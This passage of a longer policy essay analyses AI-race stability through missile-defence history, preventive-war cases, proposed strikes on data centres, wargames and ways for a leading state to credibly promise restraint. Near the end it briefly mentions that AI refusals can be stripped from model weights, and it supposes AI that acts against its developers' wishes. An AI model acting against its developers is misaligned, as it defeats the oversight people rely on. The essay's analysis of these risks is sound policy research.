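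Even a few interceptors could be useful against satellites, since a weapon that can hit a missile might also hit a spacecraft. American officials regard the Chinese weapon as a threat to their satellites, which could eventually include Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors. A single project could therefore both copy the shield and provide a way to attack it, aims the Soviets had pursued through separate programmes.

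The United States is also competing, and in September 2026 it disclosed that it already had weapons in orbit (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*). A Pentagon official then cited the Chinese test as the kind of threat the US Space Force exists to deter. Each country can now use the other's programme to justify its own, regardless of which began first.

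Russia could respond more quickly because New START has expired, which leaves it free to load more warheads onto missiles it already has. Lamb and Grego think it may do so to be sure of overwhelming an American defence, though this is still a forecast.

### Would a faster shield bring the same response?

| Defence | What its builder deployed | Main response | Time until a new weapon entered service |
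|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, from 1962–63 | 64 interceptors by 1970 | American MIRVs and decoys | 7–8 years |
| SDI, from 1983 | Nothing | Soviet countermeasure plans and an upgraded anti-satellite weapon | 8 years |
| American system, after 2002 | 44 interceptors | New kinds of Russian weapon; a larger Chinese arsenal | 17 years |
| Golden Dome, from 2025 | No interceptors in orbit yet | Protests; a Chinese test in space | None so far |

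Four episodes without an attack are mildly reassuring. If each missile defence had an even chance of provoking an attack, there would still be a one in 16 chance of seeing none in four independent cases. These cases also overlap in their participants and weapons, so they provide less evidence than four independent cases would.

A larger problem with this evidence is that waiting was fairly safe in all four cases. The United States in the 1960s and the Soviet Union in the 1980s had forces large enough to get through any existing shield, even after absorbing a first strike. China after 2002 was in a weaker position, but it faced only a few dozen unreliable interceptors. None of these governments had to decide what to do about a shield that would soon stop most of its surviving warheads, so the cases provide little evidence about the situation that most worries critics of partial shields.

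The responses were also slow. The Pentagon approved the development of MIRVs in late 1964 and fielded them about six years later. The Soviet countermeasures of 1987 would have taken about eight years. Pimpale thinks a leader with a large enough AI advantage could build its missile defence in three to five years. If the rival started work on the same day and needed six to eight years, it would have no new weapon to counter the defence for one to five years after the defence was finished. The rival's own AI might speed up the design of decoys and missiles, though a rival far behind in AI would get less help.

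Soviet leaders needed time to understand the American programme as well as to build a response. They moved from alarm in 1983 to confidence in 1987 because their scientists could study the programme, some of them with American colleagues who discussed its flaws in public. A government facing a secret AI programme might have less information and less time to study it, and might then plan for the worst, as McNamara did.

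Some responses are much faster. In the earlier worked example, the shield stops 180 of the 200 warheads that survive the leader's first strike. If the rival doubles the warheads on each missile, and the same share of missiles survives, 400 warheads remain and 220 get through. The leader's threshold for striking out of fear rises from 2.4 to 12 per cent. The rival has restored much of its lost deterrent without building any new missiles, but each of its silos is now a more tempting target and its own first strike is more powerful.

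This works only for a state with spare warheads and room for them on its missiles. Russia could probably do it quickly, but China would have to make many of the warheads first. A state with neither might accept the risks of launch on warning, which it can adopt faster than it can build new weapons.

A rival may also find it easier to attack a shield in space than one on land. In the 1960s, destroying the defences around Moscow would have meant exploding nuclear weapons beside a city of millions. A rival could disable unmanned interceptors in orbit without killing anyone, and could perhaps deny responsibility. It might attack when only a few dozen were in orbit, since a full constellation would be much harder to remove. The leader could take the loss of its satellites as the start of a nuclear attack. No government in the earlier episodes had to decide whether to attack a missile shield in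 orbit, because nobody had deployed one.

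## Whether states that were ahead attacked before their lead closed

The states that built or planned those missile defences did not use them to cover a first strike, but this is weak evidence of restraint because the defences gave them little lead. A harder test is how states behaved when they had a clear military advantage, expected to lose it and discussed attacking while they still could. Since 1945 this has happened mainly when a state with nuclear weapons saw an enemy about to acquire them or build many more.

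### The United States and the Soviet bomb

From 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. The historian Marc Trachtenberg writes in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) that talk of preventive war was common in Washington and persisted until about 1954. In 1950 the Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the general who ran its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

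NSC 68, a policy paper that Paul Nitze and others wrote for President Truman in 1950, predicted that the Soviet stockpile would grow quickly, to about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. The paper considered a preventive war but rejected it, because the drafters doubted that American bombs could force a surrender and expected the Soviet army to be able to overrun most of Europe and Asia in response. They added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

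The doubt about the bombs was well founded. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon had estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself defeat the Soviet Union. So the Soviets had a serious means of retaliation before they had any nuclear weapons, although it threatened America's allies rather than America itself.

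By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear bombs. In a note to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment. He decided against it, and by early 1955 his official policy ruled out preventive war. He asked a group of officers what anyone would do with a victory that left a starving ruin from the Elbe to Vladivostok, an objection that did not depend on the risk of retaliation.

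Trachtenberg argues that the shifting balance still affected American policy. The government avoided widening the Korean War in the winter of 1950–51, when it thought it was unready for a larger conflict, and became much more willing to threaten escalation after it rearmed. A temporary lead may therefore make a state tougher in a crisis without leading it to plan an attack.

### Two plans against China's bomb

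William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000) reconstructed the American debate about China's nuclear programme in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a grave danger. In July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied conventional air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

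China could not strike the United States, but it could attack Taiwan or American forces in Asia, and its troops had fought the Americans to a stalemate in Korea. The United States also had reasons besides fear of retaliation to hold back. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a few Chinese bombs would change the balance of power very little, since China would be unlikely to use them and risk an American nuclear attack. He also doubted that the United States had found all the important sites. If an attack missed some, China might still test a bomb, and the United States would have suffered the political damage without preventing the test.

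On 15 September 1964, seven weeks before a presidential election, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear weapon than have the United States make an unprovoked attack alone. They left open joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador was no more interested than Khrushchev had been. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

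Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the Ussuri River in March 1969. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. China had by then tested a hydrogen bomb and was working on longer-range missiles. It probably had a few dozen weapons at most, some of which could reach Soviet territory.

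The best-known account of the Soviet debate is *Breaking with Moscow*, a memoir by Arkady Shevchenko, a diplomat who later defected. According to Shevchenko, the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to remove the Chinese threat with a massive nuclear attack, but General Nikolai Ogarkov replied that one or two bombs would not be enough and that even after a larger attack the Soviet Union would face an endless war against a vast population. The leadership also worried about the American reaction. The memoir is weak evidence of what the Politburo intended, and some of the Soviet hints may have been a bluff to get China to negotiate. If so, the bluff worked, because border talks opened that October.

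### Osirak

Israel attacked before its lead closed. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, the reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel had an undeclared nuclear monopoly in the region and expected to lose it to a government that did not accept Israel's existence. Prime Minister Menachem Begin did not wait because bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and because he feared that the opposition would not attack if it won the election at the end of the month.

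Iraq could not easily retaliate because it was fighting a war with Iran and its missiles could not reach Israel. The attack was also much easier than one on China's programme would have been, since the main target was a single, known site. The consequences for Israel were mostly diplomatic. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, and the United States delayed a delivery of aircraft.

It is less clear whether the raid preserved Israel's lead. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much more determined weapons programme. Israel gained some time, but Iraq's programme became harder to monitor.

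### Iran, and the claim that a shield invites attack

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and the United States joined by striking three nuclear sites. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, and a growing stock of ballistic missiles. It had no nuclear weapons, but it could fire missiles at Israeli cities and American bases. Israel and the United States attacked again in 2026. Defense Priorities, a think tank that opposed a war, described the preceding American build-up as the largest in the region since the invasion of Iraq in 2003. American and Iranian officials were holding talks during the build-up.

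Israel also had the best-tested missile defences in the world, so this is the only case that bears directly on shields. A few weeks before the second attack, Bermant argued in *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War* (2026) that a government that feels safe behind a shield may see its own attacks as much less risky. He thinks this shaped Israel's decision to attack in 2025, because Israel believed it could absorb Iran's retaliation with manageable civilian casualties.

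The shield did perform well, though less well than it had the year before. In April 2024 Israel and its partners stopped 99 per cent of about 320 Iranian missiles and drones. In the twelve-day war of 2025, according to the Israeli military, it stopped 86 per cent of the missiles, and the rest helped to kill at least 33 Israelis and wound more than 3,500. (The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the first includes slow drones.)

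If deaths rise in proportion to the number of missiles that get through, stopping 86 per cent cuts deaths to about a seventh, so without the shield the same missiles would have killed about 235 people. The true figure would probably have been higher, since a defence gives priority to missiles heading for populated places. The difference in deaths could matter a good deal to a government wondering how long its public would support a war. Israeli aircraft were also destroying launchers on the ground, so the shield faced a smaller retaliation, as in the classic argument about partial defences.

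But the shield does not explain the timing. Its success in April 2024 gave President Biden a reason to urge restraint, and he reportedly told Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "take the win". Bermant himself credits Iron Dome, Israel's short-range system, with sparing it a ground offensive in Gaza in 2012. He also suggests that if Ukraine had had strong missile defences in 2022, Russia might have judged the risks of invading very differently. Israel had no missile defence when it bombed Osirak.

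The biggest change between April 2024 and June 2025 was in Iran's own position. Israel had destroyed Iran's Russian-supplied air defences, which Bermant accepts strengthened Netanyahu's resolve. It had also badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran had armed partly to deter an Israeli attack. The United States had a new president who was willing to take part. Any of these could have tipped the decision, and together they would probably have been enough even if Israel's missile defences had been somewhat worse.

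The 2026 attack fits Bermant's claim less well. The earlier war had severely depleted Israel's stock of interceptors, and in December 2025 Eyal Hulata, a former head of Israel's National Security Council, warned that the country's defences would struggle to keep pace with Iran's missile production. Nearly a third of Israelis still lacked adequate protection. If Israel's government had been willing to attack because of its missile defences, it should have become more cautious. Bermant answers that Washington overestimated how safe its allies were.

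Another possibility is closer to the theory of preventive war. If Iran was building missiles faster than Israel and the United States could build interceptors, the attackers' defenses were becoming less reliable, which gave both countries a reason to attack before their advantage shrank further. Hulata's warning makes this plausible, but the records that could confirm it are still secret.

The second war also used up over half of the American inventory of high-end interceptors, according to a September 2026 study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarised in CNAS's *Featured Reports*. A leading state that uses its shield in one war may have much less of it in the next crisis.

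None of this transfers easily to nuclear weapons. A shield that stopped 86 per cent of the 200 warheads in the earlier worked example would let through 28. A government that accepts 33 deaths as a consequence of attacking has not shown that it would accept 28 nuclear explosions.

### How much retaliation explains

| Leader and target | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Main retaliation to fear | Did the leader attack? |
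|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No | Conquest of Western Europe | No |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1949–54 | Yes | The same, and a growing number of atomic bombs | No |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | No | Attacks on Taiwan or American forces in Asia | No |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Yes, a few | A long land war and some nuclear strikes | No |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | No | Very little | Yes |
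| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | No | Missiles at Israeli cities and American bases | Yes |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2026 | No | The same, and attacks on Gulf states | Yes |

No leader in the table attacked a state that already had nuclear weapons. This fits the view that fear of nuclear retaliation restrains leaders, but the table covers only seven decisions. If the three attacks had been spread at random among the seven cases, there would still be a 29 per cent chance that all three hit states without nuclear weapons.

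Fear of nuclear retaliation also cannot explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before 1949 or China in 1964. The explanation works if it includes conventional retaliation, since the Soviet and Chinese armies could each have started a terrible land war, whereas Iran could not have done that to Israel. But it is easy to stretch "retaliation" after the event to cover every case, and American officials in 1964 gave at least as much weight to how little they expected the balance of power to shift and to the risk of missing some nuclear sites.

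The attacker's identity fits the cases in the table better than the target's weapons do. Israel took part in all three attacks and in none of the four cases of restraint, a pattern with only a 3 per cent chance of arising at random. Israel may have been more frightened, because it is a small country whose enemies have repeatedly fought it. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010), is consistent with this. It examined cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or considered attacking, the nuclear programme of a country without nuclear weapons, and found that states were more likely to do so if they had already fought that country, if its government was highly autocratic and if the two had very different foreign-policy interests.

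Fear of retaliation probably limits what a leading state will risk, while how close it comes to that limit depends on how threatened it feels and how likely an attack is to succeed. Fear of retaliation seems to deter all-out attacks most reliably. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024 and 2025 even though only Israel had nuclear weapons, presumably because it trusted Israel not to use them in response to a conventional attack. A state considering a limited strike on an AI project might make a similar judgment.

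### A proposal to plan strikes on data centres

In August 2026, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who works there and is a former national security official in the Obama administration. The study assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. It recommends that Washington hold an exercise on when and how it might block a Chinese AGI project, and that it prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first.

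*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) lists sabotage by agents, cyberattacks and conventional bombing of data centres among the options. Stokes thinks a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He worries much more about bombing. According to the Taiwanese news report *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (蕃新聞, 2026), he concedes that bombing could draw the United States and China into all-out war.

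That report also includes a reply from Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, who argued that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases in the Asia-Pacific, American data centres and targets in the United States. He also called for a stronger Chinese nuclear arsenal, and said he wanted to deter an attack, not start a war. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, and a country that threatens retaliation may not carry it out. Still, his reply raises the prospect of retaliation, which was missing in the Osirak case.

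The United States would be acting on the leader's preventive motive if it struck while still ahead, and on the rival's if China had already broken through. The proposal covers both situations, but a strike made while still ahead would look much more like American plans against China's bomb, since it would require confidence about a programme that American intelligence might understand poorly. Stokes's study also gives a good reason for caution, arguing that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance because a state might fail to turn the technology into wealth and military power. If that is right, the shift in power that a strike is supposed to prevent could be slower or smaller than its planners fear, as Robert Johnson said of the Chinese bomb.

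### Data centres under fire in the Gulf

Data centres have already become targets in war. Three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with explosive drones. The drones caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply. The Intercept (2026) called these the first deliberate attacks on private-sector data centres in military history.

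According to analysts cited by The Washington Times (2026), both the United States and Iran attacked data centres. Early in the war, a strike hit a data centre that handled banking transactions and was reportedly the main means of paying the Revolutionary Guards. The Guards reportedly threatened to hit Stargate, a large AI data centre in the Emirates, if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

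These attacks show how exposed data centres are. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) points out that owners protect them against intruders, but not against drones and missiles. A state would not need a large air force to damage one, which makes delay by sabotage more plausible.

Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf do not show that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI. Iran was already under bombardment and was trying to hurt its enemies and their partners, not to hold back a training run. The buildings it struck were also in two small countries without nuclear weapons. An American data centre in the Gulf is much safer to attack than one in Virginia, so a leader that builds its AI infrastructure abroad may leave part of its lead where its nuclear deterrent protects it least.

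### What officials do in exercises

Real decisions about an AI lead are still too rare to study. Deterrence is also hard to study because, as Booth and Reddie (2026) note in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, the most successful threats leave no evidence, since nothing happens. Researchers therefore use games, in which people with relevant experience respond to an invented crisis.

Some games are run as experiments, in which the organisers change one feature of the crisis, keep the rest the same and compare what the players do. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, randomly varied what players knew about a rival's AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies. This counts against the idea that an AI gap is alarming in itself. It is weaker evidence about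 a shield, because a player who reads that a rival has better AI may not conclude that the rival can soon stop most of a retaliatory strike. An experiment with few players can also miss a moderate effect.

RAND's games are more exploratory. Girven, who described the series for RAND, reports 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, which implies about 13 players per run. He says the games' purpose is preparedness, not prediction.

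*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. The players advise the president, and someone plays the National Security Advisor. They first learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support because it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI.

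Players spent much of the discussion judging whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company had built what it said it had. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage were more willing to consider measures that could undermine stability in a crisis with China, and favoured an aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. This supports Clark's worry that convincing leaders of AI's power could make them more willing to attack.

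However, the players already held their beliefs when they arrived. Every run used the same scenario, so the games cannot show what would have happened if the Chinese programme had been slower or the American lead larger. The players also faced no real risk of losing a city. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that when organisers play a game only once or twice, how and why the players reach their decisions matters as much as the decisions themselves. By that standard, Two Moonshots is useful because it identifies the belief that divided the players.

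It also identifies a second one. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

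## Whether a leader can credibly promise restraint

Some players in RAND's games would have traded part of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Such an understanding would help only if Beijing believed Washington's promises about its future behaviour, including how it would act once it was much stronger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy look for ways to make such a promise believable. They want the United States to convince its rivals that it would never "trample" them, that is, use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival as states. Under this promise, the United States could still build powerful AI and even keep its lead.

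### Why the promise may not survive the lead

Patell and Guest see two obstacles, one of which they call the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may mean little to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. If the United States pledged assets worth 5 per cent of its economy, and AI then made the economy ten times larger, the pledge would be worth only 0.5 per cent of the economy. Past good behaviour also becomes a poorer guide to future behaviour, because the lead might remove the constraints the country was under.

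The other obstacle, the type-shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change. Elections change who governs, and people who stay in office may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In the model, a rival may fully trust the present government and still attack, because it fears what that government or its successor will want later. The rival waits only if the chance of such a change is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. If it would lose a fifth as much from war as from being trampled, it will accept a risk of up to 20 per cent.

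### Public promises

A leader that publicly promises restraint gives voters and foreign governments a reason to punish it if it breaks its word. A sincere leader can accept a very large penalty because it doesn't expect to break the promise. If taking advantage of the rival were worth 10 units to an aggressive leader, a penalty of 10 or more would restrain even that leader, so the rival wouldn't need to know whether the leader was sincere or aggressive.

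It is hard to find a penalty large enough to hold a leader to a promise of restraint. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seems to gain. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state would need much less from them. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei which suggests that fear of such punishment can make assurances credible, though no survey can reproduce the temptation of a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest expect some penalty to remain, because a country that could simply outgrow its rivals would lose a good reputation by choosing to rule as a tyrant instead.

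Congress could make the promise harder to break by requiring the president to consult it before a first strike, and by closing the exceptions that let presidents keep covert action secret from most members. A law also outlasts the president who signs it, which helps a little if intentions change. But the law would have to be worded to cover a fast attack by autonomous weapons. A 2014 bill applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week, and such an attack might meet neither condition. The Trump administration also maintained that it needed no approval from Congress to bomb Iran in 2025, and a rival would take that into account when weighing American assurances.

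The promise would have to cover private companies too. According to research by Xiao that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Reassurance can also backfire, because new rules for AI-designed weapons may lead a rival to think such weapons are close.

### Costs already paid

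A government can also try to prove its sincerity by accepting an immediate loss. Mobilising troops in an ordinary crisis is expensive, so it suggests that a government is serious about fighting. Accepting a loss to show peaceful intentions works much less well.

Suppose again that trampling is worth 10 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 4 in a preventive war. The rival will attack unless it sees the payment. A restrained leader would pay up to 4 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 14, because it would avoid the war and trample the rival later. The aggressive leader would therefore make any payment that the restrained one would, so the rival can't use the payment to tell them apart. Costs that fall due later whatever the leader does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail as signals for the same reason.

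This result applies only to payments that leave the leader's strength unchanged. Scrapping the missiles that threaten a rival's silos is also expensive, but it reassures the rival whatever the leader intends, because more of the rival's warheads would survive a first strike.

### Assets in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. A leader that puts assets in escrow loses more by attacking than by holding back, which is not true of a payment. But if the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait until then and attack.

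Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead of money. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it does not control and keep using them remotely. The host would never have to return them, and could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

The United States would have to place most of its AI chips abroad for their loss to erase its lead over China in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and considers this a more important advantage than a few months of research. At that ratio, it would have to place eight ninths of its chips abroad. If it placed a third abroad and lost them all, it would still have six times as much computing power as China. Patell and Guest themselves think the United States is very unlikely to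 accept such an arrangement today.

A leader strong enough to overpower its rival might also be strong enough to take the chips back from the host. The host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so the leader would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. That would be harder, but the host would need considerable nerve to destroy the chips. Iran's drone attacks on data centres in the Gulf suggest that another country could also destroy them when nobody had broken a promise. The leader would then have less to lose by breaking its own promise.

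### Weapons that cannot strike first

A more ambitious approach is to build weapons that would not work in a first strike. The idea of an "active shield" comes from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines built molecule by molecule. Drexler observed that defence had traditionally required weapons also useful for attack. He thought automated systems could defend without being useful for attack, because they could assess the situation before firing. One of his examples was a defence in orbit that would shoot only at large flights of missiles, and might not even be able to tell whose missiles they were.

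Patell and Guest apply the idea to weapons that AI might help to design. The rival would have to be sure that the locks were real and that the leader was not secretly building unlocked replacements, which raises the same problems as verifying a treaty. Locked weapons would also have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal, or the leader could attack with the rest. The coded locks on American nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they prevent unauthorised use by individuals and do not restrain the government that holds the codes.

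A rule against firing first would achieve nothing if applied to a missile shield, because a leader that struck first would use its interceptors only against the retaliation. A useful lock would therefore have to disable the interceptors if their owner struck first. This resembles "automatic degradation", another of Patell and Guest's proposals, in which evidence of a first strike would lock or destroy some of the attacker's own assets.

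| Leader's shield | Warheads arriving if the rival strikes first | Warheads arriving if the leader strikes first | Suspicion at which the leader does better to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | Above 20% |
| Stops 180 in all cases | 820 | 20 | Above 2.4% |
| Stops 180, but switches off if the leader strikes first | 820 | 200 | Above 24% |

With such a lock, a partial shield would make the leader slightly less willing to strike than it would be with no shield. Drexler's undiscriminating defence might have a similar effect, because it would stop some of the leader's own outgoing missiles.

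A lock that switched off American interceptors after an American first strike would need a reliable way to detect who had attacked first, and both governments would want to interfere with it. The rival could fake evidence of an American strike, wait for the interceptors to switch off and then launch. The United States could tamper with the sensors, or begin with a cyberattack that it did not count as a strike. Even when people make the judgment, they can disagree about whether an automatic penalty applies. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany triggered that provision in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

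Simpler limits would be harder to fool. Patell and Guest suggest weapons that disable themselves over certain territory, because a machine can determine its location much more easily than who started a war. One version would be interceptors built to work only above the leader's silo fields, which would restrict them to site defence.

The leader could also train its AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can easily remove them. An AI that refused to design weapons might still do general research that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. A restriction strong enough to prevent all this might also prevent people from correcting an AI that had learned the wrong goals.

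### Reagan's offer to share the shield

Ronald Reagan made the best-known attempt to reassure a rival about a defensive lead. Within a week of announcing his missile shield in March 1983, he told reporters that a future president could offer the same defence to the Soviet Union, to show that neither side still needed its missiles. He repeated the idea in an election debate in October 1984, where his opponent, Walter Mondale, objected to giving the Soviets such advanced technology. In July 1986 Reagan wrote to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposing a treaty that would tie sharing the defence to eliminating ballistic missiles.

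At the Reykjavik summit that October, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. The United States, he said, would not share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or even milking machines. His doubt was reasonable, because Reagan's administration had tried in 1982 to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and it seemed unlikely to hand over its most advanced military technology.

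Reagan appears to have meant his promise, but his sincerity was not enough, because other presidents would have to keep it. He would leave office in January 1989, years before anyone expected a working shield. Once the shield worked, the United States would be stronger and would have less need of Soviet goodwill.

Sharing might not have helped even if those presidents had kept the promise. In the worked example, two partial shields were more dangerous than one. Sharing would have been safe only if the shields could stop a full attack or if, as Reagan proposed, the missiles were already gone. The designs would also have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat the American shield.

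### Would sharing defensive AI work better?

Unlike Reagan's shield, some defensive AI is ready for the leader to share with a rival now. Once a government publishes a fix for a flaw in widely used software, a later government cannot take it back. The rival benefits whatever it believes about the leader's future intentions.

China would have to believe that software repairs published by the United States were safe before using them. Chinese officers would be unlikely to install an American repair on a missile-warning computer without checking it for hidden access, and their AI might not be good enough to check it. They also could not tell how many flaws the United States had found and kept secret. Publishing repairs therefore offers modest reassurance, and is most useful for the civilian software that both countries run.

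Giving the rival the AI system itself would go much further, but the same system could also find flaws to attack. Sharing it also wouldn't make the two countries equal, because if Parrack is right about computing power, the United States could run about nine copies for every one China ran. The leader would therefore give up less by sharing, and the rival would be less reassured.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes a plan for giving up the lead. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up, and governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The major powers also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". A country that has given up its lead doesn't need to promise not to abuse it, so this plan avoids the problem that Patell and Guest try to solve. But the United States still restricts sales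 of advanced chips to China. Until that changes, Chinese leaders can dismiss an offer to share AI, much as Gorbachev dismissed Reagan's offer to share missile defense technology.

### Relying less on trust

Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI. Washington would back up the promise by writing it into its doctrine and avoiding uses of new AI capabilities that suggested it meant to subjugate others. The two countries could start with dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

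Promises of restraint may not be enough when states have too little trust in each other. Root (2026) gives one reason, using a game-theoretic model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. If two states interact only once, each does best to sabotage the other, although both would gain more from cooperating. Cooperation becomes more plausible when the model includes accumulating dangers that threaten both states, such as misuse or AI that acts against its developers' wishes.

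Mazarr therefore adds three other elements to his strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium: better intelligence about Chinese AI, enough American investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and resilience, which he considers the most important. Parts of this strategy are in tension. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's AI while hiding and dispersing some of its own. If China also hid and dispersed some of its AI, both countries would be safer from attack but would know less about each other. Chinese leaders might also see American investment to keep up as an attempt to get ahead.

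Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy depends less on what a rival believes. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. Their strategy would combine a resilient AI ecosystem with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. It aims to leave decision-makers with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

This is a more reliable basis for stability than a promise, because it still holds if a government changes its mind. It suits the rival especially well, since a state with quieter submarines and spare command links needs less reassurance about the leader's intentions. If the leader adopts the strategy, however, it could recreate the original problem, because interceptors over American cities would also count as a way to counter an adversary's weapons. Rideout is reassuring if the leader limits it to data centres,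 networks, command posts and silos.

### A promise that lasts as long as the lead

The leader may not have to promise restraint forever. Patell and Guest point out that a rival that expects to catch up needs to trust the leader only until then. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers a sustained, decisive American lead unlikely. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), however, describes the view that AGI could let a leader entrench its position permanently, alongside the opposing view that rivals will invest and imitate until they catch up.

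A promise that covers a short period is easier to believe because the leader's intentions have less time to change. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the leader will turn aggressive. The cumulative risk is 19 per cent after two years and 27 per cent after three, so a rival that accepts a risk of up to 20 per cent would rely on the promise for two years but not for three.

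A rival that holds off must trust the leader from its last good chance to attack until the day it catches up, and the risk grows with that time. In the earlier example, the leader needs four years to build its shield and is then the only side with one for seven months. If the rival could still attack just before the shield was finished, it would have to trust the leader for seven months, with a 6 per cent risk. If its last good chance came at the start of construction, it would have to trust the leader for more than four and a half years, with a 38 per cent risk.

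A leader's promise of restraint also needs to be less convincing if the rival doubts that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the leader will get it if it is, and a 60 per cent chance that the leader would then trample the rival. The overall risk is 15 per cent. If the rival would attack at anything above 12 per cent, the leader only has to reduce the last figure from 60 to 48 per cent, which imperfect promises might achieve.

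A closing lead also makes the promise harder to keep, because an aggressive leader loses something by letting its advantage expire. Patell and Guest include this loss in a version of their model. If trampling is worth 10 to the leader, and the prospect of the rival catching up is as bad as losing 5, the penalty for breaking the promise must be at least 15, rather than 10, to restrain the leader. An escrow or public commitment that was sufficient when the lead looked secure may therefore fail as the lead runs out.

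The same fear can occasionally expose an aggressive leader. If it would rather fight immediately than hold an advantage it could never use, it will refuse a large enough penalty, while a restrained leader will accept one. The rival then learns that the leader is aggressive, but the refusal also brings on the war that the promise was meant to prevent.

The rival could reduce the leader's fear by also promising how it would behave after catching up. If this promise cut the leader's expected loss from 5 to 1, the penalty needed to restrain the leader would fall from 15 to 11. Patell and Guest concentrate on American promises and leave mutual ones for future research, but a leader is much more likely to let its advantage expire if it expects to be safe afterwards.

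## Which arms-control lessons carry over

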